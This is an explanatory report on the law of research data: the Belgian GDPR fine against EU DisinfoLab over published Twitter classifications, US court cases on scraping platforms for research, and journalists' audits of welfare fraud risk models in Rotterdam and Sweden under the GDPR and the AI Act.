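EU DisinfoLab argued that it had a legitimate interest in publishing its sources. The authority agreed that the group could legitimately want to invite debate about its data and defend its reputation. But the release failed the necessity test, because EU DisinfoLab could have pseudonymised the files and given access case by case to people who signed a confidentiality agreement. The authority also doubted that critics needed the raw data, and suggested that a clear account of how the commercial software worked might have satisfied them. That suggestion is less convincing, because a description of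 the software would not have shown whether the study had put a particular account in the wrong group.

The release also failed the balancing test. EU DisinfoLab argued that the tweets were public and that Twitter's privacy policy mentioned reuse for research. The authority answered that people who tweet about a scandal may expect others to comment on their politics, but don't expect to be put on a list of supposed Russophiles. Nor does someone who mentions their sexual orientation in a Twitter biography expect it to circulate in a file about the Benalla affair. EU DisinfoLab also argued that Twitter names were already pseudonyms, but some consisted of a first name and surname, and nobody had checked how easily a reader could identify the people behind the others.

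Publishing the biographies was a further breach because some revealed political opinions, religious beliefs or sexual orientation, and EU DisinfoLab could not point to any exception that allowed this. It also had not told the people concerned.

This time the journalism exemption did not help. According to the authority, a journalist who publishes personal data must weigh the public interest against each person's privacy, considering factors such as how well known the person is. EU DisinfoLab could not have done this for thousands of people in the short time between deciding to publish and publishing. By this reasoning, a newsroom can still name people it has considered individually, but it can rarely release a large dataset that includes names.

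The authority reached the same conclusions about Vanderbiest's two files, for which it held him solely responsible. It considered them more dangerous than EU DisinfoLab's because of the biographies.

### The fines and the reaction

The Belgian authority first proposed only a warning and a reprimand. It had to consult its French counterpart, the CNIL, because most of the people in the data were in France. In October 2021 the CNIL objected and asked for a fine, citing the number of complaints, the sensitivity of the data and the seriousness of the breaches. The Belgian authority then added fines to the reprimands, but kept them low because those fined were a small non-profit and an individual.

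EU DisinfoLab and Vanderbiest had apologised publicly, and Vanderbiest had quickly taken his files down. By the end of 2018 the organisation had appointed a data protection officer, written the missing documents and set up an email address for people who wanted to exercise their rights. It told the authority that the proceedings had already changed how it worked, so a reprimand would be enough. It also asked the authority to withhold its name, fearing that publicity would lead to more harassment of its staff. The authority refused, partly so that the people in the files could cite the decision if anyone used the labels against them.

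According to Computable, David Stevens, the authority's chair, said that people who share something publicly do not have to accept every later reuse of it. The decision is less restrictive than that remark suggests, since it let EU DisinfoLab reuse public tweets for the analysis.

### What a lawful version would have needed

EU DisinfoLab could easily have fixed most of the problems with the analysis. The study took about two weeks, and an impact assessment need not have delayed it much, because the GDPR allows one assessment to cover a set of similar projects. A group that regularly studies Twitter could write one in advance and update it when its methods change.

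The assessment should cover other harms as well as leaks. In its draft guidelines of April 2026, the EDPB tells researchers to consider whether their work, including the publication of results, could lead to discrimination, stigma or reputational damage. If EU DisinfoLab had asked what would happen to a teacher it wrongly labelled a Russophile, it would have had good reason to delete the biographies, replace account names with codes and store the key separately.

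A notice on EU DisinfoLab's website could have replaced 55,000 individual messages, provided that it explained the method, the safeguards and how to object. It is harder to argue that individual notices would have taken too much effort for the 3,300 people whom the study classified by their politics, since the researchers had their account names. For studies that advance notice would spoil, the guidelines suggest informing people individually once notice would no longer harm the study. In one of the guidelines' examples, researchers studying public social media profiles notify users through the platform and let them object.

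The political labels are the hardest part to make lawful. EU DisinfoLab could hardly have asked thousands of hyperactive accounts for explicit consent, and those with something to hide would have refused. It could have relied only to a limited extent on the exception for data that people have manifestly made public. Under the guidelines, revealing one piece of special category data does not make other data of the same kind public, so a user who tweets support for a party has not made public a supposed sympathy for Russia.

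The remaining option is national law. The EDPB lists national laws intended to permit research on special category data, including those of France, Germany and Denmark. The list contains no Belgian law, though it is not exhaustive. A national exemption for journalism or academic expression could also lift the ban on processing such data. Without either, the safest study design would label only accounts whose owners openly state their political allegiance. But this would exclude accounts that conceal their politics, which are often the ones a disinformation study most needs to examine.

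### How others could have checked the findings

The critics had good reason to demand the data. EU DisinfoLab was about to make a contentious claim about who had driven a scandal that damaged the French president, and its classification contained errors. Scientists are supposed to let others test such claims, and Vanderbiest was following that norm when he published the files. The authority accepted as a mitigating circumstance that someone connected with his university had suggested publishing them.

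An error in the files could do the most harm to the people listed in them, and publication made any error worse. A false positive slightly distorts a table of percentages, but next to a person's name it is a false statement about their politics. People who wanted to check their own label could have made an access request, which would not have revealed the label to anyone else.

The EDPB draft addresses both concerns. It lists verifiable results as an indicator of research, but says that publishing directly identifiable data is normally appropriate only in certain fields, such as political science research on politicians, or with the person's consent. These guidelines would not have justified publishing EU DisinfoLab's files, but they make it easier to argue that researchers can meet their duty of openness by giving critics supervised access to the data.

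Pseudonymising the files would not have made them safe to publish, because anyone can search for the exact words of a public tweet and find its author. If the tweets were removed, critics could reproduce the statistics but could not judge whether an account belonged in its group. Belgian law now also forbids researchers to publish special category data, such as political labels, even in pseudonymised form. Guidelines on anonymisation may clarify what researchers can release. The European Data Protection Board set up a team to finish them by the summer of 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*.

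EU DisinfoLab could instead have published its code, its search terms and the totals for each group, and let other researchers examine the tweets and labels in a secure computing environment. Those researchers would have signed an agreement not to identify or contact anyone. They would also have needed to be able to run their own classifiers, which the NYU team could not do on Facebook's locked laptops. Someone other than EU DisinfoLab, such as a university archive, should have decided whom to admit, because EU DisinfoLab could otherwise have kept out its harshest critics.

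Such an arrangement requires researchers to keep the data, which the guidelines allow when others need it to reproduce the results. EU DisinfoLab destroyed its data in September 2018 with a bailiff supervising, so it could no longer offer anyone a lawful way to check the study. Copies of the files it had released were still circulating online when the authority issued its decision.

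## US court cases on scraping for research

The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR, under which the Belgian authority fined EU DisinfoLab for its handling of people's data. American companies have instead used computer-crime law, contract law and, more recently, copyright against scrapers. In the main cases, the people whose data was scraped were not parties, and their privacy came up only because the companies raised it.

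### Fake job seekers and the anti-hacking law

Civil rights groups have long tested employers and landlords by sending them applicants who differ only in race or sex. Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to test hiring websites such as LinkedIn, Monster and Glassdoor the same way. They planned to create fake job seeker profiles and vacancies to see whether race, gender or age affected where a site's algorithm ranked a candidate. Each fake profile and vacancy would state that it was not real, so nobody would waste time on it.

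The websites' terms prohibited false information or fake accounts. If breaking those terms counted as unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the study would be a federal crime. In 2016, before starting the study, the two professors sued the government with two other researchers and a journalism non-profit, arguing that the law violated their right to free speech. The government answered that they faced no credible threat of prosecution, but did not rule it out. The head of the Justice Department's computer crime section testified that charging someone on similar facts was not "impossible", although he did not expect it.

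In *Sandvig v. Barr*, Judge John Bates of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in March 2020 that breaking a consumer website's terms is not in itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He reasoned that terms of service give people poor warning of what is criminal, because they are long, change often and go mostly unread. He also objected that the government's reading of the Act would turn each website owner "into his own legislature". He held that a user lacks authorisation only if she bypasses an "authentication gate", such as a password that verifies she has access rights. The researchers in the case, Wilson and Mislove, would not bypass any gate because they would log in with passwords for accounts they had created.

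Because the study was not a crime, Bates dismissed the case as moot and never decided whether the First Amendment protects this kind of research. He noted that breaking the terms could still have civil consequences. He also left open what would happen if researchers used a real company's details to pass a check, as Wilson had once done on CareerBuilder, or continued after a website sent them a cease-and-desist letter. Other courts do not have to follow his ruling.

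### Open and closed gates

The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, was paid to look up a number plate in a police database, which he did with his own valid login. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, filed a brief that relied heavily on *Sandvig* and warned about how treating misuse of permitted access as hacking would affect online discrimination testing.

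The Court reversed Van Buren's conviction by six votes to three. Under its "gates-up-or-down" test, a person either can or cannot enter a computer system, and either can or cannot enter a particular area within it. The database was open to Van Buren, so he did not exceed his authorised access by using it for a corrupt purpose. But in a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether only a technical barrier can close a gate or whether a contract or policy can too. A website can therefore still argue that its terms closed the gate.

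In May 2022, the Justice Department adopted a policy against bringing charges merely because someone had broken a website's terms, giving fictional accounts on hiring websites as an example. The policy reduced the risk of prosecution, but companies can still sue, and a later administration could withdraw it.

hiQ Labs, a company that used public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees were likely to leave their jobs, tested the civil side of the law. LinkedIn told it to stop in 2017, and hiQ sued to keep its access. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, sided with hiQ in 2019. The Supreme Court told it to reconsider after *Van Buren*, and it reached the same result in 2022. It was ruling on a temporary injunction, so it decided only that hiQ had a serious case, but it reasoned that a page anyone can view without a password has no gate to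 close. In a passage quoted by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the judges warned that letting companies like LinkedIn decide who may collect public data that they do not own risked creating "information monopolies".

hiQ then lost on contract. In November 2022 the district court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using contractors who viewed profiles through fake accounts. The companies settled the following month, with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn. hiQ's victory under the CFAA had not protected it from a claim that it had broken an agreement it had accepted.

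### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit with British and American branches, publishes reports on hate speech and disinformation. *Toxic Twitter*, published in February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, examined ten accounts that Twitter had banned and Musk had restored. It estimated that they would bring in up to $19 million a year in advertising revenue. CCDH had collected 9,615 of the accounts' public tweets using SNScrape, a tool that works through Twitter's own search function.

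CCDH had used a different source, Brandwatch, for a 2021 report on opponents of vaccination and a 2022 article on hate speech. Brandwatch was a company that received posts from X under licence so that its customers could study their brands and markets. CCDH was not a customer. According to X's complaint, it borrowed the login of the European Climate Foundation, which was a customer.

X, newly renamed from Twitter, sued CCDH in July 2023. It claimed that CCDH had broken X's terms by scraping and violated the CFAA by entering Brandwatch's system. It also claimed that CCDH had interfered with X's contract with Brandwatch and induced Brandwatch to break it. X sought "at least tens of millions of dollars", the amount it said it had lost when advertisers paused their spending after reading CCDH's work.

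In *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc.* (2024), Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed all four claims. "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech," he wrote. He applied California's anti-SLAPP law, which allows an early end to lawsuits over speech on public issues unless the plaintiff shows it will probably win. X argued that it was suing over data collection, not speech, but Breyer treated the collection as newsgathering, which the law also protects. The anti-SLAPP law covered only the state-law claims, so he assessed the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) claim under the ordinary rules for dismissal.

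The contract claim failed because X could not show losses that it was entitled to recover. Under California law, it could recover only losses that both sides could have foreseen when CCDH accepted the terms in 2019. Breyer did not think that CCDH could have foreseen Musk's takeover, the return of banned accounts and the loss of advertisers after CCDH's report. X's lawyers also conceded that X was not claiming any damages it would have suffered if CCDH had scraped the tweets and thrown them away, so the alleged harm came entirely from what CCDH published. Under the First Amendment, X could not recover for that harm without meeting the strict requirements of a defamation claim, and it had not brought one.

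X then asked to add the cost of investigating the scraping and improving its defences. Breyer refused. CCDH's report had named the tool and the accounts and given the number of tweets, so he saw little left to investigate. He accepted that large-scale commercial scraping can overload a website, but found it implausible that a search for 9,615 tweets had done so.

The CFAA claim also failed because X had not alleged a qualifying loss. The Act requires a loss of at least $5,000, and since *Van Buren* it must come from technological harm such as corrupted files. X had paid for lawyers and an internal investigation, but it did not allege that CCDH had altered or deleted anything, and the servers belonged to Brandwatch. On the claims about X's contract with Brandwatch, Breyer held that CCDH had not made Brandwatch do anything, because any failure to secure the data must have come before CCDH gained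 access.

Researchers won less than Breyer's language suggests. He did not decide whether using Twitter's search through SNScrape counted as scraping, whether X could enforce its ban against a group like CCDH, or whether the borrowed login made CCDH's access unauthorised. The login was the most vulnerable part of CCDH's conduct, because a password issued to someone else closely resembles the authentication gate that Bates described in *Sandvig*. Brandwatch might have had a better claim than X, but it did not sue.

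X has since changed its terms in ways that would help it in a similar case. The terms that took effect in November 2024 set damages at $15,000 per million posts for anyone who accesses more than a million in a day, so X would no longer have to prove that such a loss was foreseeable. CCDH's collection would have fallen far below that threshold, but a study of a national election might exceed it. The new terms also sent disputes to Texas courts, where a defendant would probably lose the benefit of California's anti-SLAPP law.

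### The appeal

X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, arguing that its claims concerned "data security" (MediaPost, *Musk Battles Hate Speech Researchers*) and rested on unlawful access and scraping, not on the reports (MediaPost, *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*). The ACLU, the Knight First Amendment Institute and EFF supported CCDH in an amicus brief (EFF, *Brief of Amici Curiae*, 2024). They wanted a broader ruling than Breyer's, and argued that a ban on scraping should be void as contrary to public policy when a platform uses it against researchers who gather public information (NYU Engelberg Center). If a court accepted that argument, a platform could not revive its claim by finding a better way to calculate its losses.

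The Ninth Circuit had heard oral argument by the start of October 2026, and the judges appeared sceptical of X's case, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned the contract damages, and another doubted that the non-profits could be liable for publishing true information. Breyer's dismissal stands unless the court reverses it, but judges' questions at a hearing only roughly predict how they will rule.

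Even if CCDH wins, other defendants may find it harder to get out of a lawsuit early. In October 2025 the Ninth Circuit decided in another case that defendants can no longer immediately appeal a federal judge's denial of an anti-SLAPP motion, according to Haynes Boone's *Ninth Circuit Eliminates Right of Immediate Appeal* (2025). A small research group that loses such a motion may therefore have to pay for document searches and perhaps a trial before a higher court considers its free-speech defence.

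The prospect of a lawsuit can stop research even if no court ever rules on the case. Breyer cited a 2023 survey of 167 academics and researchers that found they had cancelled, paused or changed more than 100 studies of X. Over half of those interviewed said they feared that X would sue them. X also restricted researchers' access to its data in other ways, so fear of litigation may not explain every abandoned study.

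### What contracts can forbid

Two cases against Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraping tools and scraped data, show when a contract claim can fail even against a commercial scraper. In *Meta v. Bright Data*, Judge Edward Chen ruled in January 2024 that the terms of Facebook and Instagram did not prohibit scraping public pages while logged out. The terms governed "use" of the services, which he read as use through an account. Bright Data had accounts, but when it scraped without logging in, it was in the same position as any other visitor. Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped pages that required a login, and dropped the case the following month.

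This result depended on the wording of Meta's terms, and another company can word its terms differently. In *X v. Bright Data*, X relied on terms that treat merely viewing the site as agreement to a contract. According to Courthouse News, Bright Data replied that X could not create a contract by putting a link at the bottom of a web page. US courts are often reluctant to enforce such terms against people who never clicked to accept them, but a visitor who clearly knew about the terms has a weaker defence.

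Judge William Alsup dismissed X's complaint in May 2024 largely because the contract claim conflicted with federal copyright law. He wrote that copying public data from social media "should generally be governed by the Copyright Act", as quoted in Law360's *Data Scraper Prevails In Spat With X Corp., Judge Finds Copyright Preemption* (2024). X's users own their posts and give X only a non-exclusive licence, which would not normally let X stop others from copying them. Enforcing X's terms would give it much of a copyright owner's power over works it did not own. X could also block copying that the law permits as fair use, a doctrine that often protects research and criticism.

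Alsup's third objection was that X's terms restricted things that nobody can copyright, such as likes and user names. A commentary on the legal analysis site JD Supra questioned how restricting these things could conflict with copyright law if the law does not cover them. Alsup's answer would be that Congress left them out so that everyone could use them.

Defendants had usually lost when they relied on the Copyright Act's express ban on state laws that duplicate copyright. The law blog guest post *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For* praised Judge Alsup for asking instead whether the contract undermined federal policy. The law firm Skadden (2024) said the ruling was arguably a significant departure from many years of case law. Other judges may not follow it, so researchers who cite the argument cannot count on it succeeding.

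### How judges weighed users' privacy

LinkedIn made the most serious privacy argument in these cases. More than 50 million of its members had used a setting that stopped the site from announcing changes to their profiles. An employee who quietly updates her profile may be looking for a new job, and hiQ offered to warn employers that she might leave. The Ninth Circuit found little evidence that people with public profiles expected the information in them to stay private, and noted that LinkedIn itself sold recruiters a service that alerted them to profile changes. The court let hiQ continue for the time being, even though its product could have harmed particular people at work.

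X's lawyer told the court that the CCDH case was about protecting users' privacy, Courthouse News reported. Breyer answered that security and safety had "nothing to do with this case", because CCDH had collected only public tweets. It had not taken passwords or account numbers, or even details such as relationship status and advertising interests, which were at issue in an earlier case between Meta and BrandTotal. X also argued that scraping takes away users' ability to delete or change their posts. Breyer replied that people who tweet publicly can't expect that the public won't see a tweet before it is gone.

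That reply was good enough for ten prominent accounts whose tweets had been seen 2.5 billion times, but it would be less convincing for ordinary users. Reading a tweet before its author deletes it is different from storing it in a permanent, searchable database. The Belgian authority made a similar point about the tweets in EU DisinfoLab's files. X had also weakened its argument by supplying users' posts to Brandwatch, whose customers could analyse both the posts and the people who wrote them.

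Breyer's reasoning allows researchers more freedom than EU DisinfoLab had but does little to protect people whose data is collected. He did not have to consider whether CCDH could have used fewer tweets, removed names or stored the data more securely, because none of X's claims depended on this.

### Lawsuits over technical blocks

A platform that loses arguments about public pages can try to restrict access to them. In a later order on X's proposed new complaint against Bright Data, the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that people can still see posts on X without logging in, but that X may limit how many they view from one internet address. A scraper can get round such a limit by sending requests through many addresses.

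Companies have begun to argue that scraping by evading defences against bots breaks Section 1201 of US copyright law, which prohibits bypassing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity, an AI search company, and three scraping businesses, including SerpApi, alleging that they had evaded Google's defences to take Reddit posts from its search results. Google sued SerpApi that December.

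Section 1201 avoids several of the problems that defeated X. It does not require a contract, so it can apply to someone who has never opened an account. Alsup's argument about conflict with copyright law does not work against it, because Section 1201 is itself part of copyright law. A successful plaintiff can also choose damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of bypassing without proving its losses. If CCDH had evaded a block and a court had counted each of its 9,615 tweets as a separate act, the minimum damages would have been about $1.9 million.

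Fair use might not protect a researcher either. In a 2010 case about software that played *World of Warcraft* automatically, the Ninth Circuit ruled that someone can violate the ban on bypassing access controls without infringing copyright. It left open whether fair use is a defence. Congress provided a few exceptions, and the Librarian of Congress can add temporary ones every three years, but researchers who sought one for testing AI models did not get it in 2024.

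Whether scraping violates Section 1201 depends largely on what counts as a technical measure. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York rejected a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had violated the section by ignoring robots.txt, a file site owners use to ask automated programs to stay away from certain pages. He compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not physically stop anyone. A login is clearly a stronger barrier. CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from bots) and limits on requests are harder to classify because they block some visitors from pages that remain open to everyone else.

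### A study that moves behind the login

Suppose a researcher in California is studying whether a social network promotes extreme political posts. Without an account, she slowly collects 10,000 posts from pages that anyone can open. Under *hiQ*, she has a strong defence to a CFAA claim, though courts outside the Ninth Circuit may disagree. The company would struggle to win a contract claim unless it could show that she knew of its terms and that they applied to visitors without accounts. Her main risk comes from getting around technical blocks. If the site starts refusing her requests and she switches internet addresses to continue, the company could argue that she violated Section 1201. If some of the posts are by people in the EU, she may also have to comply with the GDPR. EU law also gives qualifying researchers a right to public platform data, which American law does not.

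She then logs in under her own name to see what the algorithm recommends to her. She has now accepted the terms, so if they prohibit scraping, she has probably broken them. The company can close her account at once. It may struggle to prove damages for a small study, as X did, but it could ask for an injunction or rely on a sum fixed in the terms. The CFAA risk is still fairly low while her account is valid, because she is using her own password. It rises sharply if the company explicitly revokes her permission and she logs in again. The Ninth Circuit held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which Bates cited, that access after such a revocation can violate the Act. If she collects posts that only members or friends can see, she also can't argue that she collected nothing private.

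Finally, she invents a user with different political views, as the hiring study would have done with job seekers. *Sandvig* supports her if the site gives an account to anyone who asks, and the Justice Department's policy makes prosecution unlikely. But the false details will usually be a second breach of contract, and the company could also claim fraud if it can show that it relied on them and suffered a loss. Her legal position would be much weaker if she borrowed a real person's login, used a real company's details to pass an identity check, or created the false account to get back in after a ban. *Sandvig* covers none of these, and a court could treat each as getting past a closed gate.

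## Auditing welfare risk scores for discrimination

Outsiders who want to audit a welfare agency's risk scores have to ask the agency for its code and data. They cannot use scraping or fake accounts, because the agency doesn't publish the scores and outsiders cannot sign up to test the system. Lighthouse Reports (2023), a non-profit newsroom, made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests about such systems in a dozen countries. In Rotterdam its reporters obtained the model but not the results of the fraud investigations it triggered. They did get investigation results in Sweden, but without the model.

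### Rotterdam

In 2017 Rotterdam began using a machine learning model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model used 315 variables, including age, gender, language skills and case workers' comments on appearance, to give each person a score between 0 and 1. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people. Some investigations involved home visits, and small errors led to benefit cuts or large repayment demands.

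The reporters asked Rotterdam for its welfare risk model's documentation, evaluations, code and training data. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city supplied the source code and its own evaluations and, after about a year of negotiation, handed over the trained model. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. The reporters found that the code behind the charts contained real rows of training data, though without names, phone numbers or postcodes. Rotterdam said this "should not have happened" and asked them to delete the data. After consulting privacy experts and media lawyers, the reporters relied on the GDPR's exemption for journalism, restricted access to the data and decided to delete it after publication.

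To test whether a trait alone raised the score, the reporters made two copies of the data, changed everyone to a man in one and a woman in the other, and ran both through the model. They counted a person as flagged if the score was in the range of the top tenth. Women were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as men. People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch, and migrant mothers were more than five times as likely as single Dutch men. Age affected the score most, yet the training data included only 52 people under 27. The city's evaluation had found the model only 50 per cent better at finding fraud than random selection.

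Rotterdam accepted the findings of bias and said it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests. It had stopped using the model in 2021, after government-backed auditors warned that some of the data could bias the results, according to a copy of the investigation published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

The city also withheld the labels showing which people investigators had found breaking the rules, on privacy grounds. The reporters could therefore show that weak Dutch language skills raised a person's score, but not whether the model flagged innocent people with weak Dutch more often than other innocent people.

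Rotterdam had good reason not to hand over individual welfare recipients' records, because the hundreds of details in each one could identify a person to a neighbour or case worker even without a name. But privacy law would probably not have stopped the city from calculating error rates for each group and releasing only the aggregate figures, as Amsterdam later did for the same newsroom.

### Sweden

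The Swedish Social Insurance Agency used a model to score people who applied for temporary parental benefit, which pays parents who miss work to care for a sick child. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet first asked about the agency's risk-scoring systems in October 2021, and the agency refused their requests for three years. It argued mainly that disclosure would help fraudsters avoid detection. It also refused to say how many people a model had flagged. As an experiment, the reporters asked for information that the agency had already published in its annual reports, and the agency called that confidential too. Lighthouse Reports' account does not mention a refusal based on data protection law.

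Other authorities have refused to release information on other grounds. Feathers (2023) wrote in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that American agencies regularly turned him away by claiming it was a trade secret.

The Swedish reporters got their data from ISF, an independent body that supervises the agency. ISF had concluded in a 2018 report that the model did not treat people equally, and it released the data behind that report after the agency had refused to. The data covered 6,129 people investigated in 2017 and recorded whether each had made a mistake in their application. The model had selected 5,082 of them. The other 1,047 were a random sample, which allowed the reporters to estimate how often each group really made mistakes.

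The model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select women as men, although women made no more mistakes in the random sample. It was almost 2.5 times as likely to select people with a foreign background (those who were born abroad or whose parents both were) as other people. Among applicants who had made no mistake, it flagged people with a foreign background 2.4 times as often as people with a Swedish background.

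However, when the model flagged someone with a foreign background, it was 1.2 times as likely to be right as when it flagged someone without one. An agency that wants each investigation to find a mistake could cite this figure in its defence, but an innocent applicant would care more about the risk of being wrongly investigated. The agency's fairness procedure was lenient enough to pass a model that selected nearly four times as many women as men. The model passed when the reporters applied this procedure to the 2017 data.

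The agency did not dispute the reporters' analysis. It argued that wrongly selecting some groups more often did not disadvantage them, because a human investigator made the final decision. It refused to provide newer data or the model's input variables, so the reporters could not say what caused the differences or whether they persisted after 2017.

Data protection law later helped hold the agency to account. In June 2025 Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection, citing the Lighthouse article in its opening letter (*Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*). The agency stopped using the model that summer, so IMY closed the case without deciding whether the model had been lawful (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). The agency told Computer Weekly that it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's AI Act (*Swedish welfare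 authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*).

### Why a bias test needs sensitive data

European law prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule disadvantages an ethnic or other protected group without an objective justification. The discrimination need not be intentional. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) points out in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* that it can stay hidden from both the victim and the organisation. Someone who is refused a bank loan sees only her own result, and the bank may not know its customers' ethnicity.

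Suppose an agency scores 1,000 applicants, 900 of whom have made no mistake. The model wrongly flags 90 of those 900, or 10 per cent, which the agency considers acceptable. An auditor then adds each person's ethnicity:

| Applicants who made no mistake | Number | Wrongly flagged | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| Majority group | 750 | 60 | 8% |
| Minority group | 150 | 30 | 20% |

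An innocent person from the minority is 2.5 times as likely to face an investigation, but without the ethnicity field, the auditor would see only the first row.

Removing ethnicity from a model's inputs does not prevent discrimination, because a postcode or another variable can act as a substitute. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025) explains that a developer needs ethnicity data to find out which variables are substitutes. Ethnicity is special category data, which the GDPR bans developers from using unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, but consent is valid only if people give it freely, and someone who depends on an agency for rent money may not feel free to refuse. Other exceptions require a specific law, and van Bekkum knew of no national law in Europe that allowed the use of sensitive data to correct bias in AI.

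The ban does not affect tests for age or gender discrimination, which EU equality directives also prohibit, because age and gender are not special category data. For ethnicity, auditors often have to use a substitute, such as language in Rotterdam or foreign background in Sweden. Van Bekkum describes an audit of a Dutch system for detecting student grant fraud, in which the auditors lacked sensitive data and tested for bias against groups that the law does not specifically protect.

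### The exception in the AI Act

Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, created an exception that allowed the provider of a high-risk AI system to use special category data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A provider is, roughly, whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. Many systems used in areas such as hiring, education and essential public services count as high-risk.

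Providers had to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- They limited reuse of the data and protected it with up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- They let only authorised people see the data, under a duty of confidentiality, and documented their access.
- No other party received the data or had access to it.
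- They deleted the data once they had corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ended.
- They recorded why they had needed the data.

Van Bekkum interprets the exception as covering only bias in the datasets used to develop a system, not bias that arises when someone uses the system in a new setting. The exception also excluded organisations that use a system (deployers) and any system that was not high-risk. The Dutch dating app Breeze, for example, could not use the exception, even though the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had told the company that it must adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination.

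Outside auditors could not use Article 10(5) either, because they are not providers and the fourth condition prevents a provider from showing them the data. A contractor who follows the provider's instructions might not count as another party, but an independent auditor does not follow them. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a checklist on which providers verify that their testing environments allow no external access to the data. Because of the fifth condition, an auditor who arrives after the provider has corrected the bias may find no data left to check.

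The condition applies to data about individuals, so a provider can still publish error rates for each group. Auditors who collect their own data can still rely on consent or on national exemptions for research and journalism.

### What the digital omnibus changed

The European Commission proposed amending the AI Act in November 2025 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU technology law. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. They replaced Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a, which extends the exception to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. Breeze could now use the exception, as could a welfare agency that bought its model from someone else. The explanation in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the example of risk scores for people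 applying for public permits.

Article 4a keeps the six conditions, including the ban on access by other parties (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 4a AI Act*). It allows the organisations it newly covers to test for bias but does not require them to. Providers of most high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias, but the omnibus postponed that duty to 2 December 2027 (DLA Piper, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A separate omnibus bill, still in the legislative process in July 2026, would amend the GDPR, including its rules on access requests (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

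The extension to deployers might help some outside auditors of frontier models. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority for professional purposes, so a researcher who tests whether a public chatbot ranks job applicants differently by ethnicity could claim to be one. This argument is uncertain because Article 4a covers detecting *and* correcting bias, and an outsider can only detect it. The extension would not help anyone audit a welfare model that only the agency can run.

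### The case against a broad exception

Governments have repeatedly used records of ethnicity and religion against the people in them. Dutch municipalities recorded residents' religion before the Second World War, and the German occupiers used those records to find Jews for deportation. The US Census Bureau supplied population data that helped the army remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast in 1942. In 2013 a newspaper revealed that police in southern Sweden had kept a register of thousands of Roma, including children. Even well-meaning officials cannot control what a later government or another department does with the data they collect.

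In slides published by the French regulator CNIL (2023), van Bekkum listed data breaches and unforeseen new uses among the objections to a new exception. He also warned that some people might not apply for benefits if they had to state their religion on the form. The slides show that the European Parliament's text of May 2023 added the ban on passing the data to third parties. The ban limits these dangers, but it also keeps the data from independent auditors.

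These objections apply more strongly to a permanent ethnicity field in an agency's main database than to a one-off sample that a separate team holds for a few months and then deletes. Not collecting ethnicity data also does little to stop profiling when an agency uses close substitutes, such as language. About 20 of the variables in Rotterdam's model concerned language.

### Testing without releasing the data

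Auditors can estimate ethnicity from surnames or neighbourhoods, but the GDPR's ban covers such estimates too, as *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* (2018) notes. Wrong guesses also tend to hide discrimination. If the auditor in the example above guessed wrongly for one in five people in each group, at random, the error rate would appear to be about 13 per cent for the minority and 9 per cent for the majority, when the true rates are 20 and 8 per cent. To correct for this, the auditor would need to know how often the guesses were wrong, which requires a sample of people whose ethnicity is known.

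A trusted intermediary can hold the sensitive data instead. ISF did something similar in Sweden when it gave reporters five versions of its dataset, each containing only one trait, such as gender or foreign background. Nobody could link the versions to build a fuller profile of a person, but the reporters also could not test whether the model especially disadvantaged women with a foreign background. An intermediary that already holds ethnicity data lawfully, such as a statistics office, could receive the risk scores from an agency and return only the error rates, so the agency would never learn anyone's ethnicity.

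Synthetic data, which imitates real records without describing real people, is safer to share but can make an audit's results wrong. The Rotterdam reporters repeated their tests on synthetic data and mostly got similar results. But when they compared men and women without adjusting for other traits, women were more likely to be flagged in the real data, while men were slightly more likely to be flagged in the synthetic data.

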